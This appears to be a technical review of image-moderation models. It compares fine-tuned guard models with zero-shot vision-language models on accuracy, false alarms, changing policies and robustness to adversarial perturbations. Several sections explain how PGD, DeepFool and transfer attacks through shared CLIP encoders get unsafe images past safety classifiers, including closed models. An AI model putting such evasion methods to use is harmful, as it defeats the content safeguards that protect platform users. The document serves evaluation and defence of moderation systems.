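Moderation might simply be harder to attack than recognising objects. There are only two labels, and the signs of violence or nudity often cover much of the picture, so a small perturbation might have more to hide. Q16 is strong evidence against this. It had the same task and drew its test images from the same collection, and it too relies on CLIP, yet PGD brought it almost to zero. Having only two labels doesn't protect CLIP either. One of the 13 datasets in *Robust CLIP* asks whether a tissue sample contains a tumour. CLIP scored 52.0% on it when clean, about what guessing would give, and 0.0% under attack. (A score below guessing is possible because the attack knows the right answer and pushes the model away from it.)

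The format of the answer is a better explanation. When a model answers an open question, nearly any change makes the answer wrong. Schlarmann and colleagues exploited this by ending their attacks with the targets "Maybe" and "Word", which are wrong answers to almost every question. A moderation model that replied "Maybe" would not have made the error the attacker needs, so the attack in UnsafeBench had a much narrower target.

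A narrow target makes the search longer but doesn't seem to make the model safe. The attackers got LLaVA to write all six of their sentences for every photograph they tried, and "this image is safe" is no more unusual than an instruction to visit a web address. Those attacks used a prompt that asked for a caption, however, and a moderation prompt might hold the model more firmly to its original answer. None of these studies ran thousands of steps against a moderation prompt, but doing so would probably bring LLaVA close to zero at a budget of 0.01.

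Random noise might also have produced some of DeepFool's successes against LLaVA. Noise of the same size as DeepFool's perturbations changed 5.5% of LLaVA's correct labels. If DeepFool changed the same labels for the same reasons, they would account for only about a tenth of its successes.

### Attackers who don't have the whole model

An attacker sometimes needs only part of a model's weights. If a platform keeps its moderation model private but builds it around a public image encoder such as CLIP, an attacker can craft perturbed images using the encoder alone.

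Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks*, tested LLaVA-1.5, BLIP2 and InstructBLIP on perturbed images. They computed the perturbations against each model's encoder, without using its language model, and limited them to 8/255, about three times UnsafeBench's limit. They asked each model to describe the image and checked whether the description matched one of the image's own captions better than any other image's captions. Under PGD, InstructBLIP's success rate fell from 37.8% to 1.9%, and LLaVA's from 36.6% to 13.1%.

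LLaVA also did better than InstructBLIP in UnsafeBench, possibly because the two models use different encoders. When the encoders were tested on their own at matching images with captions, InstructBLIP's EVA-CLIP fell from 64.1% to 1.1%, while LLaVA's CLIP fell from 57.7% to 10.4%.

The same attacks did much less harm when the models had other information to use. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions that often come with explanatory text, the perturbations cut the encoders' accuracy below 1%, but the models' scores fell by less than 7%. Cui and colleagues suggest that the text helps the model, and that a perturbation does less damage when the question concerns a part of the picture it didn't target. In one example, they altered a photograph of two sheep so that it matched the words "a photo of a sheep" less closely. LLaVA then misidentified the animals but still answered questions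 about the rest of the scene, and it identified the sheep correctly once the prompt gave more context.

The first reason is little reassurance for a moderation service that has only an image. A written policy describes what counts as violence but contains no information about whether a given picture is violent. The text of a social media post could help, unless the poster wrote it to mislead. The second reason does make attacks harder for people who know only the encoder, because they have to guess which features of the picture will make the model call it unsafe.

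Perturbations also transfer between models. Schlarmann and colleagues gave LLaVA photographs they had altered to fool OpenFlamingo, which has a different language model but the same encoder. At a perturbation size of 4/255, LLaVA's caption score fell from 115.5 to 25.5. When OpenFlamingo was given photographs altered to fool LLaVA, its score fell from 79.7 to 8.3. They conclude that a shared encoder makes closed models vulnerable too. Spoiling a caption is easier than forcing a chosen moderation label, so the transfer would probably be less reliable for someone trying to get a specific image approved.

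GPT-4V's encoder isn't public, so attackers can only use attacks that rely on queries. Square gives some idea of what such attacks can do, since it lowered CLIP's result from 69.8 by more than 40 points without using gradients. But Square needs class scores, and a service that returns only "allowed" or "removed" gives an attacker far less information.

### Are AI-generated images easier to perturb?

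Qu and colleagues found that most classifiers were less robust on AI-generated images than on web images. The MultiHeaded classifier's average score fell the most, from 0.507 to 0.408, even though its developers had trained it on AI-generated images. InstructBLIP was the exception, as its average rose from 0.563 to 0.634. The table separates the two attacks that left the conventional classifiers with enough correct labels to compare.

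| | FGSM, web | FGSM, generated | DeepFool, web | DeepFool, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHeaded | 0.707 | 0.474 | 0.321 | 0.157 |
| Stable Diffusion filter | 0.603 | 0.353 | 0.047 | 0.069 |
| LAION NSFW detector | 0.603 | 0.451 | 0.423 | 0.325 |
| Q16 | 0.497 | 0.313 | 0.170 | 0.115 |
| NudeNet | 0.105 | 0.076 | 0.092 | 0.082 |
| LLaVA | 0.784 | 0.648 | 0.458 | 0.469 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.621 | 0.648 | 0.163 | 0.324 |

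To find out why, the researchers looked at the confidence of four conventional classifiers, meaning the probability each gave to its chosen label. Before the attack, confidence tended to be lower on images that the attacks succeeded on, and lower on AI-generated images than on web images. They also measured the cross-entropy loss before and after FGSM. The loss on AI-generated images generally started higher and rose more than the loss on web images.

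Both findings fit a simple condition on the margin $m$ between the scores of the correct label and the other one. For a small perturbation, FGSM changes the label if

$$m < \varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x m\rVert_1$$

Low confidence means a small margin. A large rise in the loss suggests a steep gradient, so the same pixel change moves the score further.

The rise in the loss is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends partly on the starting confidence. Suppose a classifier is 90% sure of one image and 75% sure of another, which gives margins of 2.2 and 1.1, and a perturbation lowers both margins by 1.5. Only the second label changes, and the loss rises by 0.30 on the first image and 0.63 on the second, although both scores moved equally far. A greater rise for AI-generated images could therefore reflect the classifier's lower confidence on them. The LAION NSFW detector's median confidence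 was close for the two kinds of image, but it was still easier to fool with generated ones, so a steeper gradient may be involved there.

Neither measurement covers the generative models or shows why confidence is lower on AI-generated images. Qu and colleagues found that the AI-generated images were noisier and more complex on average than the web images, but they didn't test whether that was the cause. The two collections also differ in what they depict and in how many images are unsafe.

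The gap between web and generated images matters less against a capable attacker. PGD reduced the conventional classifiers' scores to nearly zero on both kinds of image. LLaVA scored 0.712 on web images and 0.587 on generated ones under PGD, but under DeepFool, the more effective attack, it scored 0.458 and 0.469, a difference well within the variation between samples. InstructBLIP did better on generated images under all three attacks. Qu and colleagues suggest that AI-generated images might also make it easier to jailbreak vision-language models (get them to ignore their safety training). They leave this for future work, and the results for these two models give it only mixed support.

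## Does fine-tuning make moderation more accurate, and on which images?

Fine-tuning makes a moderation model much more accurate on images and policies like those in its training data. The gain is smaller on other image sets, where some fine-tuned models do no better than general models with no moderation training.

The main example is PerspectiveVision, which Qu and colleagues built after finding that existing classifiers performed poorly on AI-generated images. They fine-tuned LLaVA with LoRA on most of UnsafeBench and tested it on the rest. Zero-shot LLaVA had an F1 of 0.549 on the full dataset, and the fine-tuned version had an F1 of 0.844 on the test images.

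### Training PerspectiveVision

The researchers randomly split UnsafeBench into 8,109 training images and 2,037 test images. Each training example contains an image, a prompt and the correct reply. The prompt lists and defines the unsafe categories, then instructs the model to state whether the image is safe and which category it violates, if any.

Qu and colleagues removed between one and ten irrelevant categories from the prompt for each image and shuffled the rest, to keep the model from ignoring the list. If every prompt had listed the same eleven categories in the same order, the model could have learned only which pictures get the answer "unsafe".

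Qu and colleagues also made a second example from each unsafe image, with the label flipped. A picture of a stabbing might appear once with a policy that covers violence, where the correct reply is "unsafe", and again with a policy that covers only spam and political content, where it is "safe". The model has to use the policy to get both right. This step could easily have introduced errors, because the annotators recorded only the main category of each unsafe image. A stabbing is also shocking, so it could still break a rule on shocking content after the violence rule was removed. Qu and colleagues report making sure that the image broke none of the rules left in the prompt.

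The training set has about 3,200 unsafe images and 4,900 safe ones. Adding the copies with flipped labels would bring the totals to roughly 3,200 "unsafe" replies and 8,100 "safe" ones. The researchers added more "unsafe" examples to balance the two classes, then trained LLaVA once on the whole collection.

The comparison included two classifiers trained on the same images using a frozen CLIP model. One was a linear probe with eleven networks, trained for 30 passes over the images. The other was a prompt-learning classifier with eleven sets of trained prompts, each prompt made of eight vectors, and it was trained for 80 passes. In the tests, an image counted as unsafe if it violated any of the eleven categories.

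### UnsafeBench and five other datasets

Qu and colleagues also tested the classifiers on five datasets they had not used for training: morally rated photographs (SMID), nudity (NudeNet), self-harm, violent behaviour, and AI-generated unsafe images (MultiHeaded).

| F1 score | Linear probe | LoRA (LLaVA) | Prompt learning | GPT-4V, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnsafeBench test set | 0.859 | 0.844 | 0.687 | 0.717 |
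| Five unseen datasets together | 0.771 | 0.840 | 0.802 | 0.830 |
| SMID | 0.365 | 0.557 | 0.619 | 0.532 |
| NudeNet | 0.949 | 0.986 | 0.982 | 0.991 |
| Self-harm | 0.800 | 0.948 | 0.971 | 0.924 |
| Violence | 0.770 | 0.908 | 0.940 | 0.921 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.654 | 0.675 | 0.508 | 0.577 |

The fine-tuned LLaVA's lead over GPT-4V falls from 13 points on the UnsafeBench test set to one point on the unseen datasets. LLaVA's accuracy is almost the same on both (0.844 and 0.840), but the unseen datasets are easier. GPT-4V, which had no training on UnsafeBench, scored 11 points higher on them than on the UnsafeBench test set.

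That one-point lead is too small to rely on. The published F1 for all six datasets together is 0.836, but pooling them should give a score between 0.840 and 0.844, so at least one of these numbers is probably slightly wrong.

Matching GPT-4V is still a good result for an open model with 7 billion parameters. Fine-tuning's contribution is less clear, because Qu and colleagues did not publish zero-shot LLaVA's scores on the five unseen datasets.

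Fine-tuned LLaVA improves on GPT-4V more for AI-generated images than for real ones. Across all six datasets, it scored 0.790 on generated images and 0.850 on real ones, compared with 0.665 and 0.836 for GPT-4V. Combinations of the conventional classifiers scored between 0.60 and 0.68 on generated images. Qu and colleagues credit the many AI-generated images in their training data, which is plausible, but most of those images came from Stable Diffusion, so the result may not hold for newer image generators.

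The MultiHeaded dataset, though unseen, is also related to PerspectiveVision. Several of the same researchers built it for an earlier study, so its labels may reflect a similar idea of what is unsafe. It accounts for nearly all of the fine-tuned LLaVA's advantage over prompt learning on unseen data. Prompt learning did better on three of the other four unseen datasets and was within half a point of LLaVA on the fourth.

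### Why the linear probe does worse on new datasets

The linear probe scored highest on UnsafeBench and lowest on the unseen datasets. Qu and colleagues don't explain why, but the setup suggests a possible reason.

The linear probe and the prompt-learning classifier use the same CLIP features and training images, so these alone can't explain the difference. However, the probe can fit the training set more closely. Each of its networks has about 296,000 trainable values, about 24 times as many as the 12,288 in a pair of prompts, each with eight vectors of 768 numbers. This lets the probe pick up on details that happen to separate safe from unsafe images in UnsafeBench, such as the kinds of pictures that a particular search term returned.

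These details still help on the UnsafeBench test set because the random split puts images from the same searches, labelled by the same people, in both the training and test sets. They help much less on photographs from another source.

The starting point probably matters too. Like Q16's prompts, these start from handwritten sentences about something "safe" or "unsafe", whereas the probe's networks must learn what "unsafe" means from UnsafeBench alone.

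The number of trainable values can't be the whole explanation, because LoRA adjusts far more values in LLaVA than the probe has. But LLaVA also starts with broad knowledge of images and language, receives a written policy, and was trained on each example only once.

SMID is the hardest of the unseen datasets for every classifier except prompt learning, possibly in part because its labels measure something different. They record whether people find a picture morally bad, while UnsafeBench's labels record whether it breaks one of OpenAI's rules. A picture of a vaccination, for example, is unsafe under those rules, but few people would find it immoral. Some of the probe's answers that count as errors on SMID may therefore be correct under OpenAI's rules.

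Radford and colleagues found the same pattern earlier. When they trained a linear classifier on CLIP's features using ImageNet, accuracy on ImageNet rose by about nine points, but average accuracy on related datasets with different kinds of pictures fell slightly.

### Guard models on their developers' tests

PerspectiveVision is one of many guard models, which developers fine-tune to label content safe or unsafe under a written policy. The developers usually report large gains over zero-shot models.

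In *LlavaGuard*, Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two sizes of LLaVA-OneVision, a later version of LLaVA, on 4,571 examples. People labelled the images, and a model wrote explanations for the labels. The researchers also flipped some labels from unsafe to safe by changing the policy to allow the category that the image had violated. The untuned 7-billion-parameter model usually described the pictures correctly but ignored the policy, and it caught 29.2% of the unsafe images. After fine-tuning, it caught 91.4%. The fine-tuned half-billion-parameter model reached a balanced accuracy of 88.7%, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4o.

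*ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes a Google guard model fine-tuned from the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Its training data include 120,000 web images and about 10,000 generated images for each of three policies, on sexual, dangerous and violent content. Gemini 2 Flash, another Google model, labeled the images. The developers also generated images from prompts that an earlier guard model had misjudged, to train the new one on borderline cases. Training without these images left F1 about the same on sexual content but lowered it by more than two points on dangerous and violent content.

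Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision checks conversations about images. Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned it from the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision to classify both users' prompts, which combine an image with text, and assistants' replies.

*SingGuard* (2026) describes a newer family of guard models from the Chinese company Ant Group, trained on about 600,000 examples with images and 2.5 million with text only.

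| Guard model and test | Measure | Guard model | Untuned model of the same size | Another general model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard-7B, own test set | Balanced accuracy | 90.8 | 60.8 | 72.9 (GPT-4o) |
| ShieldGemma 2, sexual content | F1 | 88.6 | 82.5 | 80.3 (GPT-4o mini) |
| ShieldGemma 2, dangerous content | F1 | 93.7 | 84.2 | 91.0 (GPT-4o mini) |
| ShieldGemma 2, violence | F1 | 85.0 | 80.1 | 57.3 (GPT-4o mini) |
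| Llama Guard 3 Vision, prompts | F1 | 73.3 | not reported | 66.1 (GPT-4o) |
| SingGuard-8B, eight image-and-text sets | F1 | 90.9 | 64.9 | 83.5 (GPT-5.1) |

Most of these tests favour the guard model, because its training data come from the same source as the test data or follow the same policy. *ShieldGemma* (2024), the paper on Google's first, text-only guard model, describes its own comparison as less favourable to GPT-4, because Google's model had trained on data similar to the test sets and GPT-4 had no specific training.

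SingGuard's tests are broader than the others, but its developers trained it on the training portions of datasets also used in the tests, including UnsafeBench. On image-only tests, the 4-billion-parameter version averaged 0.914, compared with 0.857 for the best earlier open guard model. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro also scored lower than SingGuard. These results are strong evidence that one model can learn many datasets at once, but weaker evidence of how it would perform on datasets it wasn't trained on.

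### The same models on other tests

Guard models often do much worse on tests that other developers built.

When Helff and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 Vision on their own test set, it caught only 0.56% of the unsafe images. Meta designed the model to moderate conversations, not images alone, but an operator who assumed from its name that it could screen uploaded images would have had almost no protection.

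LlavaGuard did poorly on violence in Google's test. Under Google's policies, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 80.0 on sexual content, 85.8 on dangerous content and 57.0 on violence. Untuned Gemma 3, a smaller model, scored 82.5, 84.2 and 80.1. Google chose the best threshold for Gemma 3 but apparently not for LlavaGuard, so the comparison is somewhat unfair. Still, the threshold seems unlikely to explain all of the 23-point gap on violence.

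ShieldGemma 2's results depend heavily on the policy used. Google's researchers took the UnsafeBench test images closest to their three policies and relabelled them under those policies, which left 603 images, with far fewer labelled unsafe. On the sexual images, ShieldGemma 2 scored 64.2 and untuned Gemma 3 scored 50.4, so fine-tuning helped on images from an outside source. However, *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* used UnsafeBench's original labels and OpenAI's policy, and reports an overall score of 47.3 for ShieldGemma 2, compared with 56.5 for GLM-4V-9B, a general model with no safety training of this kind.

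The same paper tested QwenGuard-7B, a guard model trained on LlavaGuard's data. On LlavaGuard's test set, QwenGuard-7B scored 84.6, compared with 57.1 for the untuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On UnsafeBench, it scored 43.6 and the untuned model scored 41.7, so its lead shrank from 27.5 points to 1.9.

In SingGuard's comparison, the guard model LLaVAShield scored 0.991 and 0.965 on the two parts of MMDS, a dataset built by the model's developers, but only 0.592 on SPA-VL and 0.641 on BeaverTails-V, which come from other groups. The untuned Qwen3-VL-8B scored higher on the latter two, at 0.700 and 0.651.

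### Fewer false alarms

One of the main benefits of fine-tuning is fewer false positives, which F1 may not show. On prompts in Meta's own test set, Llama Guard 3 Vision's F1 was only seven points higher than zero-shot GPT-4o's, but its false positive rate was far lower.

| Prompts with images | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 0.891 | 0.623 | 0.733 | 0.052 |
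| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 0.544 | 0.843 | 0.661 | 0.485 |

These rates imply that about 41% of the test prompts are unsafe. Harmful content is much rarer on most services, and precision falls as it becomes rarer. If $\pi$ is the share of items that are unsafe, $R$ is recall and $F$ is the false positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

Suppose that a service checks a million items, that 1% of them are unsafe, and that both models keep the rates from Meta's test.

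| | Llama Guard 3 Vision | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe items flagged | 6,230 | 8,430 |
| Unsafe items missed | 3,770 | 1,570 |
| Safe items flagged by mistake | 51,480 | 480,150 |
| Share of flags that are right | 10.8% | 1.7% |

About one in nine items that Llama Guard 3 Vision flagged would be a real violation, compared with one in 58 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o would send almost half of all items to review, too many for automatic moderation to be useful. Llama Guard 3 Vision is more practical, but it misses more than twice as many unsafe items as GPT-4o, and deleting everything it flags would remove about eight harmless items for each harmful one. It would need a false positive rate of about 0.6%, roughly an eighth of what Meta measured, for half of its flags to be correct.

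The gap may be smaller in practice. Chi and colleagues counted GPT-4o's refusals to answer as "unsafe", so each refusal to judge a harmless prompt raised its false positive rate. Meta's test set may also contain more borderline prompts than ordinary traffic.

Newer zero-shot models can raise far fewer false alarms. When Majumdar and colleagues gave Gemini 3.5 the full policy, it wrongly flagged about 15 in a thousand random Bluesky posts. Llama Guard 3 Vision had a higher false-alarm rate on Meta's prompts, but the two tests are too different to rank the models.

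Llama Guard 3 Vision did much better at classifying an assistant's replies than at classifying users' prompts. On replies, its F1 was 0.938 against GPT-4o's 0.667, and its false positive rate was 0.016 against 0.243. Chi and colleagues attribute the difference between the two tasks to ambiguous prompts. If someone sends a picture of several objects and asks "how do I buy this", the answer depends on which object they mean, and the assistant's reply usually makes that clear. An image moderator has no reply to read, so the prompt results are more relevant here.

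### Memes from a different dataset

Harmful memes are a hard test of whether fine-tuning carries over to other datasets, because a harmless picture and a harmless caption can be harmful together. In *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*, Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026) trained three detectors on each of four datasets and tested every version on all four. Facebook Hateful Memes also includes harmless memes, Harm-C covers COVID-19, and Harm-P covers politics. They built MuPHI from generated pictures with harmful or harmless captions.

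ProCap and RGCL are specialised detectors for hateful memes, and the third detector is Qwen2.5-VL-7B with ordinary fine-tuning on the labels. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 for harmful memes and the F1 for harmless ones. Guessing scores about 50, and a detector that gives nearly every meme the same label can score much lower.

| Training dataset | ProCap, same dataset / other three | RGCL, same dataset / other three | Qwen2.5-VL, same dataset / other three |
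|---|---|---|---|
| MuPHI | 89.6 / 41.8 | 90.2 / 37.7 | 91.6 / 59.6 |
| Facebook Hateful Memes | 61.2 / 41.3 | 58.8 / 31.7 | 62.1 / 64.2 |
| Harm-C | 80.8 / 46.2 | 76.2 / 42.6 | 76.9 / 62.7 |
| Harm-P | 88.1 / 55.3 | 89.5 / 39.4 | 64.2 / 62.6 |

The specialised detectors are mostly worse than guessing on datasets they weren't trained on. Saha and colleagues suspect that detectors learn features specific to their training dataset. In a collection of political memes, for example, the same politicians and jokes recur in the training and test images, so a detector can do well by remembering which ones tend to appear in harmful memes.

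The fine-tuned Qwen model also loses accuracy in most cases, but it stays above 50 on average whichever dataset it trained on. More importantly, training on one dataset improved accuracy on another. On MuPHI, zero-shot Qwen2.5-VL scored 47.6, and versions trained on the other three datasets scored between 74.5 and 78.0. On Facebook Hateful Memes, the zero-shot model scored 53.0, and versions trained on other datasets scored between 54.1 and 64.7.

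Changing the prompt improved accuracy on MuPHI nearly as much as fine-tuning did. When Saha and colleagues asked the untuned model to describe the picture and the text separately before considering them together, its score rose from 47.6 to 75.6. The same prompt lowered the model's score on Facebook Hateful Memes to 49.8, so operators would have to test the prompt on their own images.

A stronger general model can also beat a fine-tuned one. GPT-5.5 scored 71.7 zero-shot on Facebook Hateful Memes, almost ten points above the best of the three detectors trained on that dataset. But on MuPHI, the fine-tuned Qwen model scored 91.6, while GPT-5.5 scored at most 81.2.

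### When the policy changes

Platforms change their rules, so a guard model must also work under policies that were not in its training data. A model can pass some tests of this just by rarely flagging anything. Helff and colleagues took images that violated a policy category, changed the policy to allow that category, and measured how often a model then accepted the images. The correct answer was always "safe", and the published scores imply that Llama Guard 3 Vision, which flagged almost nothing, got nearly every case right.

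*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more demanding test that pairs each of 265 images with seven or eight policies on average. Nearly every image is allowed under some of its policies and forbidden under others. A policy for medical education, for example, might permit nudity that a policy for families forbids. Half of the 2,000 test cases use policies from the same family as the training data, and the other half use new ones.

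The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL in two stages. The first taught the model to apply a written policy, with the order and labels of the rules randomised. The second used pairs of prompts about the same image, one with a policy that forbids it ($q^+$) and one with a policy that allows it ($q^-$). Part of the training loss compares the model's "unsafe" scores $s$ for the two:

$$L_{\text{pair}} = \max\big(0,\; m - [\,s(q^+) - s(q^-)\,]\big)$$

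If the required margin $m$ is 1 and an image scores 2.3 under the policy that forbids it and 1.8 under the policy that allows it (invented numbers), the loss is 0.5. The loss reaches zero only when the first score is at least 1 higher than the second. PerspectiveVision also trains on the same image under two policies, with the label flipped, but its training never compares the two answers directly.

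Song and colleagues report accuracy and a paired score, on which a model earns credit only when it correctly handles a change of policy on the same image.

| | Accuracy, familiar policies | Accuracy, new policies | Paired score, familiar policies | Paired score, new policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untuned | 54.5 | 50.7 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 51.6 | 51.6 | 10.8 | 10.2 |
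| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86.3 | 69.9 | 73.8 | 70.4 |
| GPT-5.4, zero-shot | 66.6 | 68.9 | 42.7 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, zero-shot | 70.1 | 78.3 | 45.4 | 55.9 |
| People | 88.0 | 90.0 | not reported | not reported |

Fine-tuning brought the small model close to human accuracy on familiar policies. On new policies, its accuracy fell by 16 points, to below that of zero-shot Gemini 3 Flash, which also had a higher F1 (74.2 against 67.0). The fine-tuned model was still far better than its untuned version and kept a clear lead over Gemini on the paired score. It took 0.16 seconds per image, compared with six for Gemini.

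GuardReasoner-VL, an earlier guard model, was close to guessing, even though its F1 of 57.9, averaged over the two halves, nearly matched GPT-5.4's 57.8. A model can get an F1 in the sixties on this test by flagging nearly everything, without reading the policy.

When rules were added to or removed from the policy, the version of SingGuard that reasons through the rules before answering averaged 74.2% accuracy, compared with 64.7% for the untuned Qwen3-VL-8B. This is a useful gain, but about a quarter of its answers were still wrong.

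### Keeping the general model's abilities

Ordinary fine-tuning can damage a model's existing abilities. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, QwenGuard-7B averaged 36.0 on four general tests of image understanding, while the untuned model averaged 56.9. On BLINK, one of the four, QwenGuard scored 12.1 and the untuned model 54.7. Much of this loss may come from the form of QwenGuard's answers. In one example, the prompt asked for the letter of the right answer to a question about cars, and QwenGuard returned a safety assessment of the street.

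A fine-tuned model that no longer follows an instruction about its answer may also stop following a new policy. This matters even for a dedicated moderation model, which doesn't need unrelated skills such as counting cars. In an extreme case, a model fine-tuned under a policy that allows everything called every image safe under all five policies tested.

Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce a given reply word for word. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own answers and receives a reward when its verdict matches the label. The table compares the two methods on the same training data.

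| | Untuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Ordinary fine-tuning (QwenGuard) | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard's test set | 57.1 | 84.6 | 71.8 |
| UnsafeBench | 41.7 | 43.6 | 62.4 |
| Five changing policies | 48.7 | 32.8 | 45.6 |
| General image understanding | 56.9 | 36.0 | 57.0 |

Reinforcement learning lost 13 points on LlavaGuard's test set but gained 19 on UnsafeBench, without harming the model's general abilities. It didn't improve on the untuned model when the policy changed. Adding pairs of images that differed only in the forbidden detail raised the score under changed policies to 49.4, only slightly above where it started.

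Teaching the model to describe unsafe images helped more on UnsafeBench. The researchers fine-tuned it on about 100,000 images with captions that described the violent or sexual details the model tended to leave out. This raised its score from 41.7 to 67.0 without any safe or unsafe labels, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 72.2. That is close to GPT-4V's zero-shot result but well below the 84.4 of PerspectiveVision, which was trained on UnsafeBench itself.

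Saha and colleagues also used reinforcement learning on memes, with extra rewards for explaining how the picture and text combine to cause harm. When the training data came from MuPHI, Harm-C or Harm-P, this method scored higher on unseen datasets than ordinary fine-tuning in all 27 comparisons, though the average gain was only 2.5 points. After training on Facebook Hateful Memes, results on unseen datasets got worse in seven of nine cases, which the researchers suggest may be due to inconsistent labels in that dataset.

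A simpler remedy, called WiSE-FT, dates from 2022. It averages the weights of the model before and after fine-tuning. Its developers found that an averaged CLIP model kept most of the improvement on the training task and did better than the fully fine-tuned model on other kinds of images. If $W_0$ is an original weight matrix and $W_1$ the fine-tuned one, the average is

$$W = (1-\alpha)W_0 + \alpha W_1$$

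where $\alpha$ runs from 0 (the original model) to 1 (the fine-tuned one). For a model fine-tuned with LoRA, $W_1 = W_0 + BA$, so the average is simply $W_0 + \alpha BA$. An operator could therefore try several values of $\alpha$ on PerspectiveVision without any further training, by scaling down the correction and measuring accuracy on both UnsafeBench and its own images. The CLIP results don't guarantee that this would work for a generative model, which could lose its fixed reply format at low values of $\alpha$.

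## Does ordinary fine-tuning make a classifier harder to fool?

Ordinary fine-tuning uses clean images, which nobody has altered to mislead the model. It makes a moderation model more accurate on familiar kinds of image, but the evidence conflicts on whether it also makes the model harder to fool. Qu and colleagues found a very large improvement when they attacked PerspectiveVision, their fine-tuned version of LLaVA, though part of that improvement may be because the attack was badly suited to the model. Meta's researchers attacked their own fine-tuned model, Llama Guard 3 Vision, and got most harmful prompts past it.

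### The attack on PerspectiveVision

Qu and colleagues repeated their robustness test on PerspectiveVision with the same perturbation budget of 0.01. They used 500 correctly classified images from the UnsafeBench test set and 500 from the MultiHeaded dataset, whose AI-generated images were not in the training data. The table gives the share that kept the correct label after perturbation.

| | UnsafeBench test set | Unseen AI-generated images |
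|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.986 | 0.966 |
| FGSM | 0.960 | 0.912 |
| PGD | 0.926 | 0.886 |
| DeepFool | 0.936 | 0.884 |
| Published average | 0.952 | 0.912 |

Zero-shot LLaVA averaged between 0.666 and 0.725. The improvement is just as clear when random noise is excluded from these averages. DeepFool changed more than half of zero-shot LLaVA's correct labels, compared with 6.4% of the fine-tuned model's on the UnsafeBench test set and 11.6% on the unseen images.

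### How fair is the comparison?

Qu and colleagues tested zero-shot LLaVA separately on web images and AI-generated images, while PerspectiveVision's first sample mixed the two kinds and its second came from another dataset. This difference probably matters little, because zero-shot LLaVA scored about 0.46 under DeepFool on both kinds of image, and a different mixture would hardly have raised its score to 0.94.

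Each model was also tested only on images that it had classified correctly before the attack. PerspectiveVision classifies many more images correctly, so its sample should include harder ones that zero-shot LLaVA misclassifies even without an attack. Attacks presumably succeed more easily on hard images, in which case this selection makes the improvement look smaller than it is.

The overall robust accuracy, which counts every test image, supports this. Qu and colleagues publish F1 scores instead of accuracy, but the two are related. If $\pi$ is the share of images that are unsafe and $R$ is the model's recall, then

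$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - 2\pi R\left(\frac{1}{F_1} - 1\right)$$

The recall is unknown, but it must be between $F_1/(2-F_1)$, its value if every flagged image is unsafe, and 1. With 40% of images unsafe, PerspectiveVision's F1 of 0.844 therefore implies an accuracy of at least 0.85, and zero-shot LLaVA's F1 of 0.549 implies at most 0.75. Multiplying each accuracy bound by the model's lowest score under attack gives an overall robust accuracy of at least 0.79 for PerspectiveVision and at most about 0.35 for zero-shot LLaVA. If the attacks were equally strong, fine-tuning more than doubled the share of images classified correctly under attack.

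Qu and colleagues report how much zero-shot LLaVA's scores varied across three samples, but give no such figure for PerspectiveVision. With a single sample of 500 images, chance could move a score near 0.93 by about two points either way. Chance could therefore explain the order of PGD and DeepFool, but not a gap of more than 40 points.

### What was the attack aiming for?

The attack itself raises a more serious doubt. To mislead zero-shot LLaVA about a safe image, Qu and colleagues searched for a perturbation that would make the model write "unsafe". PerspectiveVision answers in a fixed format, such as "Safety Status: Safe, Unsafe Category: None". They report using the same setup to attack it but don't state the target text for this format.

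Fine-tuning has taught the model, through thousands of training examples, to begin every reply with the same two words and give the verdict later. If the target were still the single word "unsafe", the attack's 100 steps would go toward changing those opening words, and the attack would change the verdict only by accident.

A target written in the model's own format would avoid this problem. The model already produces "Safety Status:" on its own, so the optimization would act almost entirely on the verdict and the category after it. The category could still prevent a match, because a perturbation might easily make the model call a photograph of a crowd unsafe, but not for the reason the target specifies. The reply parser would also need care, because even a "safe" reply in this format contains the word "Unsafe".

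If Qu and colleagues used the targeted loss here too, a gradient that rounds to zero can't explain the result. A badly chosen target causes a different failure, in which the gradient is large but points toward a change that doesn't help the attacker.

Some of the scores suggest that the attack was weak. PGD's 100 steps changed only 3.4 percentage points more labels than FGSM's single step on the UnsafeBench test set, and 2.6 points more on the unseen images. PGD also changed only about five times as many labels as random noise on the UnsafeBench test set (7.4% versus 1.4%). In a roughly linear model, the worst possible perturbation moves the score hundreds of times further than random noise of the same size. It would be strange if 1.4% of the images were close enough to the decision boundary for noise to change their labels, while 93% were so far from it that a shift hundreds of times larger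 could not.

Perhaps PGD fell far short of the worst case. Or the noise may not have caused any of those 1.4% of changes, because a generative model's replies can vary between runs. The fixed reply format probably reduces that variation, which would help explain why the fine-tuned model did better than zero-shot LLaVA under random noise.

### Why fine-tuning might really help

Fine-tuning could also make a model truly harder to fool by widening the margin $m$ between the scores of the right and wrong labels. With two labels, the usual training loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. This loss falls as the margin grows, from 0.31 at $m=1$ to 0.02 at $m=4$, so training keeps pushing the scores apart even after the model has the right answer.

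Zero-shot LLaVA separated safe from unsafe images poorly, so many of its correct answers were probably close to the decision boundary. The attacks on conventional classifiers also tended to succeed on low-confidence images.

A classifier's robustness depends on the ratio of its margin to the margin's sensitivity to the pixels, which is roughly the size of the perturbation an attacker needs. A wider margin alone isn't enough. If training multiplied every score by four, the margin would be four times as wide, but each pixel would also affect the scores four times as much, so the same perturbation would still change the label.

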